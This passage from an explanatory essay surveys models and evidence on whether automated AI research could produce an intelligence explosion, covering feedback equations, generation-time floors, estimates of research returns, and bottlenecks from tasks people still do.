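The step L = CA also assumes that quantity can replace quality. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, if so, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and divides AI progress into efficiency, which is the research output from each unit of compute, and capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do.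 If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold up research, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread over more tasks. Each has its own version of r, and progress accelerates only if the lower of the two is above 1. AI never takes over all the tasks in this model, but a singularity still follows if the human share shrinks fast enough.

### Computers that design faster computers

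Two computer scientists wrote down equations with this kind of feedback before economists took up the subject. In 1985 the price of computing power was halving about every four years. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that this pace was proportional to the number of computer scientists, including artificial ones. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the price would halve every two years. He also assumed that sponsors spend a constant sum each year on more machines. If c is the size of the whole community, with the human part equal to 1, then

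dc/dt = 0.087(c² − 1) + R

R is the amount of research capacity that a year's spending buys at the starting price, on the same scale as c. Because of the c² term, the community becomes infinite on a fixed date for any positive R. This takes about four and a half years if R is 1, about 11 years if R is 0.1, and a little over 21 years if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait for the singularity less than five times as long, because most of the growth comes from falling prices. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but he thought the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11-year case.

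Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, so that V = e^W. When people alone add to knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Moravec then lets computers contribute in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1)

The singularity is at t = 0, with little sign of it beforehand. Suppose people working alone would double computer speed every two years. Fourteen years before the singularity, speed is less than 1 per cent above that trend. Two years before it, computers contribute as much to knowledge as people do, yet speed is only twice the trend. In this model, a long record of steady exponential growth is almost no evidence about whether a singularity is near.

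Moravec thought V = e^W, which makes computing power (V) rise exponentially with knowledge (W), was "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. When he made computing power proportional to knowledge instead, growth was only exponential. The singularity returned when he also let the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge, so that total computing power rose with the square of knowledge.

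### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

When growth follows a power of A, anything faster than exponential has a singularity. Ord, in his August 2026 paper, shows that this is a peculiarity of using powers. His counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The percentage growth rate here is log A, which rises without limit as A does, so growth is super-exponential. To find out whether A reaches infinity, Ord adds up the time it needs for each small gain. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), where f stays positive, this total is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. The total is finite for A², so there is a singularity. For A log A it is infinite, and the solution is

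A(t) = A₀^(e^t)

This is a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three, but it remains finite at all times.

Moravec had found almost the same equation in 2003, and that squaring the logarithm produces a singularity again. Ord suggests the formula could arise if A counts AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another's work. Total progress is then proportional to A log A. But he concedes that the range of equations between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated work or ideas becoming harder to find could easily move growth outside that range. He would treat this range as a minor detail, except that real feedback takes time, which makes such intermediate growth much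 more likely.

### The time each step takes

A differential equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one, but a real trip round the loop takes time, so progress comes in steps. Ord therefore replaces the differential equation with a rule for each trip round the loop:

A(next) = A + f(A)

Let f(A) be A², with A starting at 1. In the differential equation, A reaches infinity at t = 1. In the stepped version, A goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it stays finite after any finite number of steps, however steeply f rises. If every step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so there is no singularity.

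A singularity needs infinitely many steps in a finite time. Ord's theorem states that there is one if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ and so on, add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in A add up to infinity.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink to zero, but their total is infinite, whereas times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on add up to 2. A singularity requires both a finite total time and unbounded growth in A, and exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. If the nth step takes 1/n, there is no singularity even if each step multiplies A by 2^A. There is a singularity if the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A, because the total time is finite and A still grows without bound.

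It is therefore not enough for a singularity that each AI is a bigger leap forward than the last, as in the familiar picture of an explosion. The time between leaps must also shrink, and the leaps can even get smaller if they come quickly enough. This is also why Ord warns against using the doubling time as a substitute for the generation time. If a loop always takes six months but doubles A on the first trip, quadruples it on the second, multiplies it by eight on the third and so on, the doubling time falls towards zero but there is no singularity.

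In Chalmers's argument from speed, successive doublings take two years, one year, half a year and so on. This meets both conditions, and speed reaches infinity after four years. Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still need time to build and test.

| Time elapsed | Every doubling takes two years | Doublings halve in length without limit | Doublings halve in length down to three months |
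|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× | 2× |
| 3.75 years | 2× | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | 4× | infinite | 32× |
| 5 years | 4× | – | 512× |
| 6 years | 8× | – | 8,192× |

The two accelerating versions are identical for 3.75 years. After that, the version with the floor grows exponentially, at sixteenfold a year, and never reaches a singularity. Five years of progress at the original pace of 1.41-fold a year would then take seven and a half months, which is an intelligence explosion by the looser definition.

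*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches a similar result from Jones's equation. In its main version of the delay, each improvement starts to help research only after a fixed wait, and any wait removes the singularity, however large r is. If r is above 1, growth is still extremely fast. Once A is large, its logarithm grows by a factor of roughly r during each wait. With r at 1.5 and a wait of one year, a technology that is a million times better than its starting level would be about a billion times better than that level a year later.

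The height of the floor depends partly on how much research can happen at once. Jones's equation puts no limit on this. If λ is 0.5, a company can make progress a hundred times faster by using ten thousand times as many researchers, and it can keep multiplying its speed this way indefinitely. Trammell objects in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that no number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

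Trammell adds a third quantity to λ and β, the rate at which better tools let more researchers work usefully in parallel. Such tools include an accurate simulator of the factory and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If these tools improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly but still faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without setting off endless acceleration. Self-sustaining acceleration in Trammell's model still requires an r of at least 1, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees it.

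Machine researchers may also be easier to coordinate than human ones, since they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects a large one-off gain from this. It would reduce the minimum generation time, but not to zero.

### Ord's phases

Ord thinks a floor on generation time is particularly likely. Some loops are very short, such as an agent rewriting the software that surrounds it, which can take seconds. But he expects the gains from a short loop to run out quickly if nothing else about the AI changes, while better training takes months and new chip-making equipment can take decades. If each trip round the loop improves A by a fixed percentage, he thinks an explosion might go through four phases:

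1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at today's kind of pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the generation time falls, so the growth rate climbs and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher, machine-speed rate.
4. AI approaches some ceiling and growth levels off.

Growth accelerates only in the second phase, but most of the progress could happen in the third. In the example with the three-month floor, computers improve 16-fold while the pace is rising, then 512-fold over the next two and a quarter years at a constant pace. A forecaster who saw the growth rate stop rising might conclude that the explosion had ended, when the fastest progress was just beginning.

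Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming either. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second, 30 per cent in the third, and so on. It would rise about 310-fold in a year, but its growth rate would be finite in every month. Ord adds that returns measured over a limited period can't show whether a singularity will occur, because that also depends on the returns at all higher levels. He treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity and an exponent below 1 as some evidence against it. He also suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times. That would be useful even if a singularity is impossible, because the floor determines the speed of the third phase.

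An explosion may not require growth rates that keep rising. Ord notes that a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. So a proof that singularities can't occur offers little reassurance to anyone who worries that society won't have time to react.

### The onset as a stability threshold

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, treats the start of self-amplifying progress as a change in stability. He imagines giving AI research a small extra push and asks whether its effect grows or dies away over later trips round the loop. The answer depends on a reproduction number:

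R = χa/σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, integration and training, and σ is how quickly research gets harder as AI improves. A small gain leads to larger ones if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. Neutrons multiplied in Fermi's pile in much the same way when k was above 1. In Jones's model with full automation, a is λ, χ is 1 and σ is β when progress is measured on a logarithmic scale, so Burtsev's R equals r. Burtsev's R also covers research that people still partly do.

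The threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence. More money, chips or human effort can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress doesn't show that a system has crossed the threshold. A system that has only just crossed it may look no different from one improving at an ordinary pace. Delay doesn't move the threshold, but it limits how fast gains can multiply. If R is 1.5 and each loop takes half a year, the effect of a small push can grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

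Burtsev ran simulations that differ only in a. With no feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach the threshold he labels artificial general intelligence and another 72 to reach the one he labels superintelligence. Weak feedback, with R always below 1, shortens the second interval to 53 years, and the strongest feedback he tried shortens it to less than six months. R then falls below 1 as AI nears the ceiling he built into the model. The dates aren't forecasts, because he chose the values to show different kinds of behaviour and nobody has directly measured a or χ. In the model, though, feedback too weak to sustain itself can still bring superintelligence decades closer.

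He also extends the calculation to several laboratories that learn from one another. Each laboratory can have an R below 1 while the group's R is above 1, because an advance in one laboratory improves the tools of another, whose work later helps the first. A company that measured only its own loop could therefore wrongly conclude that progress across the industry was not self-amplifying.

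## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

Once AI does all the research, each software improvement lets a company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. But it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more research. In Jones's equation, λ stands for how much extra researchers help and β for how quickly ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates if r, the ratio of λ to β, is above 1. Economists first measured β for older technologies, and others have since tried to estimate r for AI software.

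### Research productivity in chips, crops and medicine

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divide the percentage growth rate of a technology by the number of researchers working on it, and call the result research productivity. If research productivity stayed constant, a team of fixed size could keep a technology growing by the same percentage every year. Instead it fell in almost every field they examined. In an earlier version of the paper, Bloom and colleagues (2017) give these figures:

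| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% | 3.7 to 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Sales of US companies | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The number of researchers is research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. Crops have ranges because the result depends on which spending is included. At the rate in the top row, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same pace.

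Research productivity for cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so a field can get easier for a while before it gets harder. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

Research productivity fell faster each year for computer chips than for the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lowest β. Bloom and colleagues explain that demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept adding researchers, which pushed productivity down. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research productivity fell by about 7 per cent, so β is about 0.2 (7 divided by 35). Their equation sets λ at 1, so r is 1/β, which is about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the US economy. This means r can be far above 1 even while research productivity falls. The eighteenfold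 rise in chip research that Thorstad cites is a real burden, but it doesn't show that a feedback loop would die out.

An r of 5 for chips also can't be applied directly to AI. Chan and colleagues point out that research spending pays for equipment as well as people. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while the stock of chips stayed the same, and the return to adding researchers alone is lower than the return to adding both.

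Economists disagree about whether percentage growth is the right thing to measure, and the OECD considers this dispute central to the debate over this work. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title for their paper. But percentage growth is the relevant measure for the feedback loop, because software that is 10 per cent more efficient runs 10 per cent more AI researchers.

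Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the method compares each year's growth with the same year's researchers, although research can take years to pay off and knowledge goes out of date. A fixed delay wouldn't change the trend if research effort grew steadily, since every year's growth would be divided by a workforce smaller by the same proportion. Knowledge going out of date is a bigger problem, because some research only replaces what has been lost. The results are less sensitive to how one counts researchers. In the online appendix to their own paper (2019), Bloom and colleagues try two other wage measures, and β stays at 0.2 for chips and falls only to about 2.5 for the economy.

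### Reading r off the history of software

If research effort and software efficiency both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation gives a simple rule:

r = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

For example, if efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5.

The best image-recognition programs of 2017 needed one-eighteenth as much compute to run as those of 2012 for the same results, a halving about every 15 months. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared figures like this from several parts of machine learning and computer science with the growth in the number of human researchers in each field. They found that efficiency had probably grown faster than research effort, which puts r above 1, and concluded that AI able to do all AI research could plausibly set off a software intelligence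 explosion.

They also warned that efficiency is only the most easily measured part of progress. OpenAI made ChatGPT by training an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold a conversation and giving it a simple interface, and nobody knows how many doublings of efficiency that was worth. Even for efficiency, the data are limited. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements over a long period as rare in software research. Computer chess is one of the few fields that have them.

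Most later work uses the estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. They measure research effort by the number of papers published in each field, a measure that Chan and colleagues describe as a count of authors. They have only one average growth rate of progress for each field, so they assume that software improved at a constant pace.

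The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90 per cent credible interval, the range with a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value if the model is right, is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. The intervals for the other two fields both extend below 1, and the wider one runs from 0.38 to 2.71. Taken at face value, the estimates support acceleration in all three fields but establish it only for language models.

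The individual estimates of λ and β are much less reliable than their ratio. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which is hard to believe when people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call such values unrealistic. Two steady growth rates determine only the ratio, so a λ of 0.7 with a β of 0.5 would fit the same history about as well.

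They also tried measuring effort directly, as a mixture of staff and compute at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. They estimate that the company's compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year and its staff at 0.85, while language-model training became more efficient at a rate of 1.1, which is about a tripling every year. Compute took roughly two-thirds of research spending, so they give it two-thirds of the weight. On these figures, research inputs grew at

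0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

and r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or 0.96. Replacing published papers with one company's own inputs therefore moves language models from the highest of the three estimates to just below the threshold. The credible interval doesn't cover this kind of uncertainty, because it takes the choice of measure for granted.

Ho and Whitfill then lower every estimate to account for limited compute. If compute for experiments stays fixed and makes up two-thirds of the research input, only the remaining third grows as AI researchers multiply, so they divide r by three. This lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. An original estimate would have to be above 3 to imply acceleration after this adjustment, and only the very top of the language-model interval is that high. The one-third comes from how a company divides its budget today, when researchers are scarce and expensive. It doesn't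 show whether millions of AI researchers could find ways to learn more from each experiment, which could matter more than anything else in these estimates.

### From more researchers to a faster pace

Full automation would cause a jump in the number of researchers before any feedback began. Chan and colleagues estimate, by counting tokens, that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

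If a company went from 2,000 human researchers to 2 million AI ones, the low end of that range, progress would immediately become about 32 times as fast with a λ of 0.5 and about 16,000 times as fast with a λ of 1.40. The higher value would mean more than 40 years of progress, at the earlier pace, every day. Nobody expects that, so a λ of 1.40 can't hold over such a large increase.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues leave out this jump. They start from the recent pace, with software efficiency doubling in 4.5 months, and ask how the feedback alone would speed it up. They use the average values of λ and β from Ho and Whitfill and ignore shortages of compute and data. The growth rate of A, the level of software, is then proportional to

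A^(λ − β) = A^0.39

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double 8.5 times, because 1.31 multiplied by itself 8.5 times is about 10. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine doublings and add up their lengths:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A year of progress at the original pace would then take about five weeks.

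Most of the acceleration comes late. Over the 17 months, software makes as much progress as it would have made in a little over three years at the original pace, so the average speed is a bit more than double. The equation reaches infinity about two months later, so it must stop being accurate around the time it predicts dramatic progress.

The impossible value of λ makes the example faster than it should be. Since the history of software fixes the ratio of λ to β better than either number, the natural correction is to lower both together and keep r at 1.39. The next two rows of the table do this, and the last row lowers λ alone:

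| λ | β | r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Gain in efficiency by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 0.82 | 23 months | 3,900-fold |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 1.39 | 0.91 | 44 months | 15 million-fold |
| 0.70 | 1.01 | 0.69 | 1.24 | never | – |

With λ at 1, the highest value Jones's model allows, progress takes about 23 months to become ten times as fast. With λ at 0.5 it takes almost four years, and software has to become 15 million times as efficient first. Efficiency might reach its limit long before that. So an r above 1 doesn't by itself imply an intelligence explosion, because, for the same r, the improvement required before progress becomes much faster can vary greatly with λ.

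In the last row, progress slows down instead. After ten years, software is about 630 times as efficient as at the start, but its growth rate has fallen to about a seventh of what it was. This row tests how much the result depends on λ. It has weaker support in the data, because an r of 0.69 lies inside the credible interval for only one of Ho and Whitfill's three fields.

The starting pace matters too. The 4.5-month doubling time comes from recent estimates of progress in training efficiency, whereas Ho and Whitfill's growth rate of 1.1 a year means a doubling every 7.6 months. Starting at 7.6 months would stretch the 17 months to about 29. But the jump to millions of researchers could make the first doubling much shorter than today's. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates the period after full automation with fixed experimental compute and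 growing AI labour.

### Errors that would make r too high

These estimates use data from years when AI companies were also buying far more compute, so it is hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more compute. Ho and other researchers estimated in 2024 that algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Whitfill (2025) argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this method can misjudge how much algorithms and compute each contributed, because developers may spend more compute on models whose algorithms are better in ways the data don't record.

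Correcting for this might reduce the measured progress by about a factor of ten, but it would lower an r based on this series by only 23 per cent, for example from 1.9 to about 1.5. This is because r depends on the number of doublings, and the correction would reduce the gain from 22,000-fold (14.4 doublings) to 2,200-fold (11.1 doublings).

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements one at a time from a small language model with a modern design and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements individually reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but the measured improvement was only 7.9-fold because their effects partly overlapped. Even after adding published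 estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

Much of the missing progress seems to appear only in large models. Gundlach and colleagues trained models of increasing size with two designs, the transformer, introduced in 2017 and used in today's language models, and the older LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these curves to the compute typical of notable models in 2023, they estimate that switching to transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

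They found a similar pattern in a change to how developers divide compute between larger models and more training text. Together, the two changes account for 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured in doublings.

This affects r because the benefit of the transformer kept growing after 2017 as companies trained larger models, without any new idea. Someone who compares efficiency gains with the number of researchers attributes that growth to research, but it would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of increasingly large models with the same design. The models' algorithmic efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers.

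The finding lowers r by an unknown amount, but it doesn't mean that progress on fixed chips has to be slow. Leading companies already train at very large scale, so a new design as good as the transformer would give them its full benefit immediately. But such a design may be hard to find, because if its advantage shows only in large models, it may look unpromising in a small experiment. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, likewise finds that the algorithmic improvements that matter most at scale need the most compute to discover and validate. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would take longest to find the most important improvements.

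The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained for the comparison had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model. Extending the curves to the size of leading models turns small errors in their slope into large errors. The experiments also included no methods from after 2023 and did not test better training data.

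### Errors that would make r too low

Most estimates count only progress in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. They leave out post-training and the software that lets agents use tools. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. At a tripling a year, the estimates miss about two years of software progress. This overstates the gain a little, since reasoning models also cost more to run.

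Estimates of r also measure the cost of training a model, but the number of AI researchers depends on the cost of running one. Chan and colleagues report that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. We can't calculate r from these figures because better hardware explains part of the fall and nobody knows how much research effort went into the rest.

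Smarter AI researchers might be worth more than additional ones. The usual calculation assumes that a model trained with twice the effective compute is worth two of its predecessor. If numbers can't replace quality, as Tadepalli argues, it would be worth more than two. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown more slowly than efficiency, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r.

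Counting papers can bias the estimate in either direction. Only the growth rate of research effort enters the calculation, so a count that always captured half of the true effort would not distort it, but one that misses research growing at a different rate would. A count of language papers, for example, leaves out the computer vision work that heavily inspired the transformer's residual connections. OpenAI's staff and compute leave out universities, where both have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the growth of effort and raise r, possibly from 0.96 back to above 1, unless academic ideas are much less useful at the scale of a leading company.

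Some of these errors push estimates of r up and others push them down, and nobody can yet estimate the size of most of them. The record can reasonably be read as showing an r somewhat above 1 when researchers and compute grow together. The case for an r above 1 with a fixed supply of chips is much weaker, because it requires either that AI researchers can largely make up for a shortage of experiments or that the uncounted gains are very large.

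### How many researchers can work at once

Even a perfect historical estimate of r might not apply to a workforce of millions. In July 2026, Trammell added the quality of tools for working in parallel to Jones's equation. Trammell thinks these tools have rarely been the main constraint. There were usually too few researchers, so the historical record contains little information about what happens when there are too many. The growth models have a similar weakness, because economists tested them on economies in which research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research effort by orders of magnitude.

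AI research has steps that more workers can't shorten. Some calculations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so adding chips allows more runs at once but doesn't make each run proportionally faster. Researchers also have to coordinate which runs to do, because they can't try every possible model. Even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could be only 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. A million researchers therefore help only to the extent that they can make different plans and learn from one another's results.

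Copies of one AI system are currently bad at making different plans. Trammell suggests that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. He adds that copies of a model share biases much more than human colleagues do. He expects this to improve, since developers can alter a model far more easily than a human brain and could eventually build teams more varied than any human group. He still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion, but he objects to inferring its timing or its certainty from an r above 1.

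Researchers could measure the missing quantity. Trammell proposes giving the same problem, such as making a small language model train more efficiently, to larger and larger groups of AI agents for the same length of time. This would show the point at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then give the agents better coordination software and see how far that point moves. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many useful algorithms each group discovers, which would directly test how much of their threefold reduction in r is justified.

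## Research tasks AI cannot do, and how much they hold back the rest

The returns to research indicate what would happen once AI did all of the research. People still do part of it, and that part limits overall progress.

Suppose a project takes a researcher ten days, five spent writing code and five on everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times faster, it shrinks to 0.6 days, so the project takes 5.6 days and the researcher works about 1.8 times as fast. If coding became instant, the project would still take five days, which is only twice as fast. In general, if tasks that fill a share s of the time become g times faster, the whole becomes

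1 ÷ (1 − s + s/g)

times faster, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. The gains soon shrink. A second eightfold improvement in coding would take the overall speed-up only from 1.78 to 1.97. Taking over four of the other five days would do far more, because it would raise the limit from twofold to tenfold.

### When researchers change how they work

This arithmetic assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, but researchers adapt. When code takes little effort to produce, someone might build and test five versions of an idea instead of spending a week working out which is best. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If σ is 0, the tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is between 0 and 1, they are complements, so plenty of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another.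 If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and research can keep growing even if one kind of work doesn't.

If coding took half the time before AI, and researchers divide their hours in the best way afterwards, the overall gain is

[½g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

| σ | Coding eight times faster | Coding instant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.3 | 2.0× | 2.7× |
| 0.61 | 2.3× | 5.9× |
| 1 | 2.8× | no limit |

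For an eightfold improvement, the choice of σ makes a modest difference. For very large improvements it matters more than anything else.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tries to infer how much more research they were getting done. If coding used to take half their time and σ is 1, AI was as useful as making every researcher 2.83 times (the square root of eight) as fast at everything. Kwa assumes that AI gave no help with other tasks, which makes the estimate cautious in that respect.

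The answer barely changes with σ, because Kwa starts from how much code researchers produce, not how fast they produce it. If coding and other work are complements, researchers will have moved hours away from coding, so each remaining hour must have become much more than eight times as productive. If they are substitutes, researchers will have moved hours into coding, and the extra time explains part of the eightfold rise in code.

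| σ | Implied speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |

The effects cancel this closely only when code output has risen by a factor of about e², or 7.4, which happens to be close to the eightfold rise here. Kwa also concludes that σ is probably at least 0.5, because a lower value would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend less than a sixth of their time coding. On these assumptions σ cannot be 0, because people who needed code and other work in fixed proportions would at most have doubled their code output.

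All of this depends on researchers dividing their time sensibly. Someone convinced that research tasks are strict complements could instead conclude that Anthropic's staff write a lot of code that does little for research. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In an earlier METR trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. People also build things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of every task in a project, and some enjoy coding with AI. Some of the code may serve Anthropic's products rather than its research. If AI used 1.5 times as many lines for the same job, and half the code left after correcting for that were nearly worthless, the eightfold rise would shrink to 2.7-fold and the overall gain to about 1.6.

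Kwa has a good answer to the complaint that AI inflates output by writing wordier code. Output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times by the second quarter of 2026. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, so a switch to wordier AI code probably doesn't explain the increase. There is no comparable evidence against the possibility that much of the extra code is barely useful. After allowing for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than important code, Kwa estimates a gain of about 2.5 times, though some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

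Two other figures are lower. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR suspects that some answers were too high, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. In April 2026, Anthropic said that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa replies that progress depends on compute as well as people, so by one rule of thumb a 2.83-fold gain for researchers makes progress only 1.77 times as fast. The evidence fits a figure anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how its researchers' hours have shifted, which would also give a better estimate of σ.

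### Complementary tasks and weak links

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast-growing productivity, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow-growing productivity take up more of it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this "cost disease" to research. In their main model, research tasks are complements, meaning they cannot easily replace one another, so progress depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

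In this model, long-run growth depends on whether automation continues. If AI takes over a batch of research tasks and then no more, research gets a one-off boost but long-run growth returns to its old rate. If AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is permanently faster, but it remains exponential and does not become an explosion. Growth is faster because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people working on each one grows exponentially, much as it would if the research workforce were growing.

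In Aghion and colleagues' model, when σ (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) is below 1, an explosion requires AI to do every task, and even then it may not happen if ideas get harder to find too quickly. When σ is exactly 1, they find that a singularity is possible once AI does a large enough share of tasks. Trammell later found an error in their proof of this second result and supplied a correct one.

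Charles Jones calls the tasks still left to people "weak links." In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. Jones thinks AI may well speed up economic growth, but only once it has removed the vast majority of the weak links.

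Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate the size of this effect in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* Software makes up about 2 per cent of the US economy. If machines became infinitely productive at everything software now does, and nothing else changed, output would rise by about 2 per cent with a σ of 0.5. If they became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which the paper puts at a third of the economy, output would rise by half with the same σ, and by less than a fifth with the paper's preferred σ of 0.3.

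They then let automation feed back into research. If automation follows the historical pattern of US private business, economic growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In the slower scenario, an economy that will eventually automate everything looks the same for 75 years as one that can never automate 3 per cent of its tasks. So a long period of steady growth wouldn't show whether people would always be a bottleneck.

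These forecasts have less bearing on AI research than on the economy. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model has a single stock of ideas that improves every task at once, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks. The model also has no separate loop in which AI improves AI, since new ideas help research only by making the economy richer, which pays for more research. Coey (2025) argued that σ can change, because a shortage gives people a reason to invent substitutes. Both criticisms are sound, but they don't refute the idea of weak links, because an AI company may know exactly which task is holding it up and still be unable to automate it.

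### Tadepalli's two conditions

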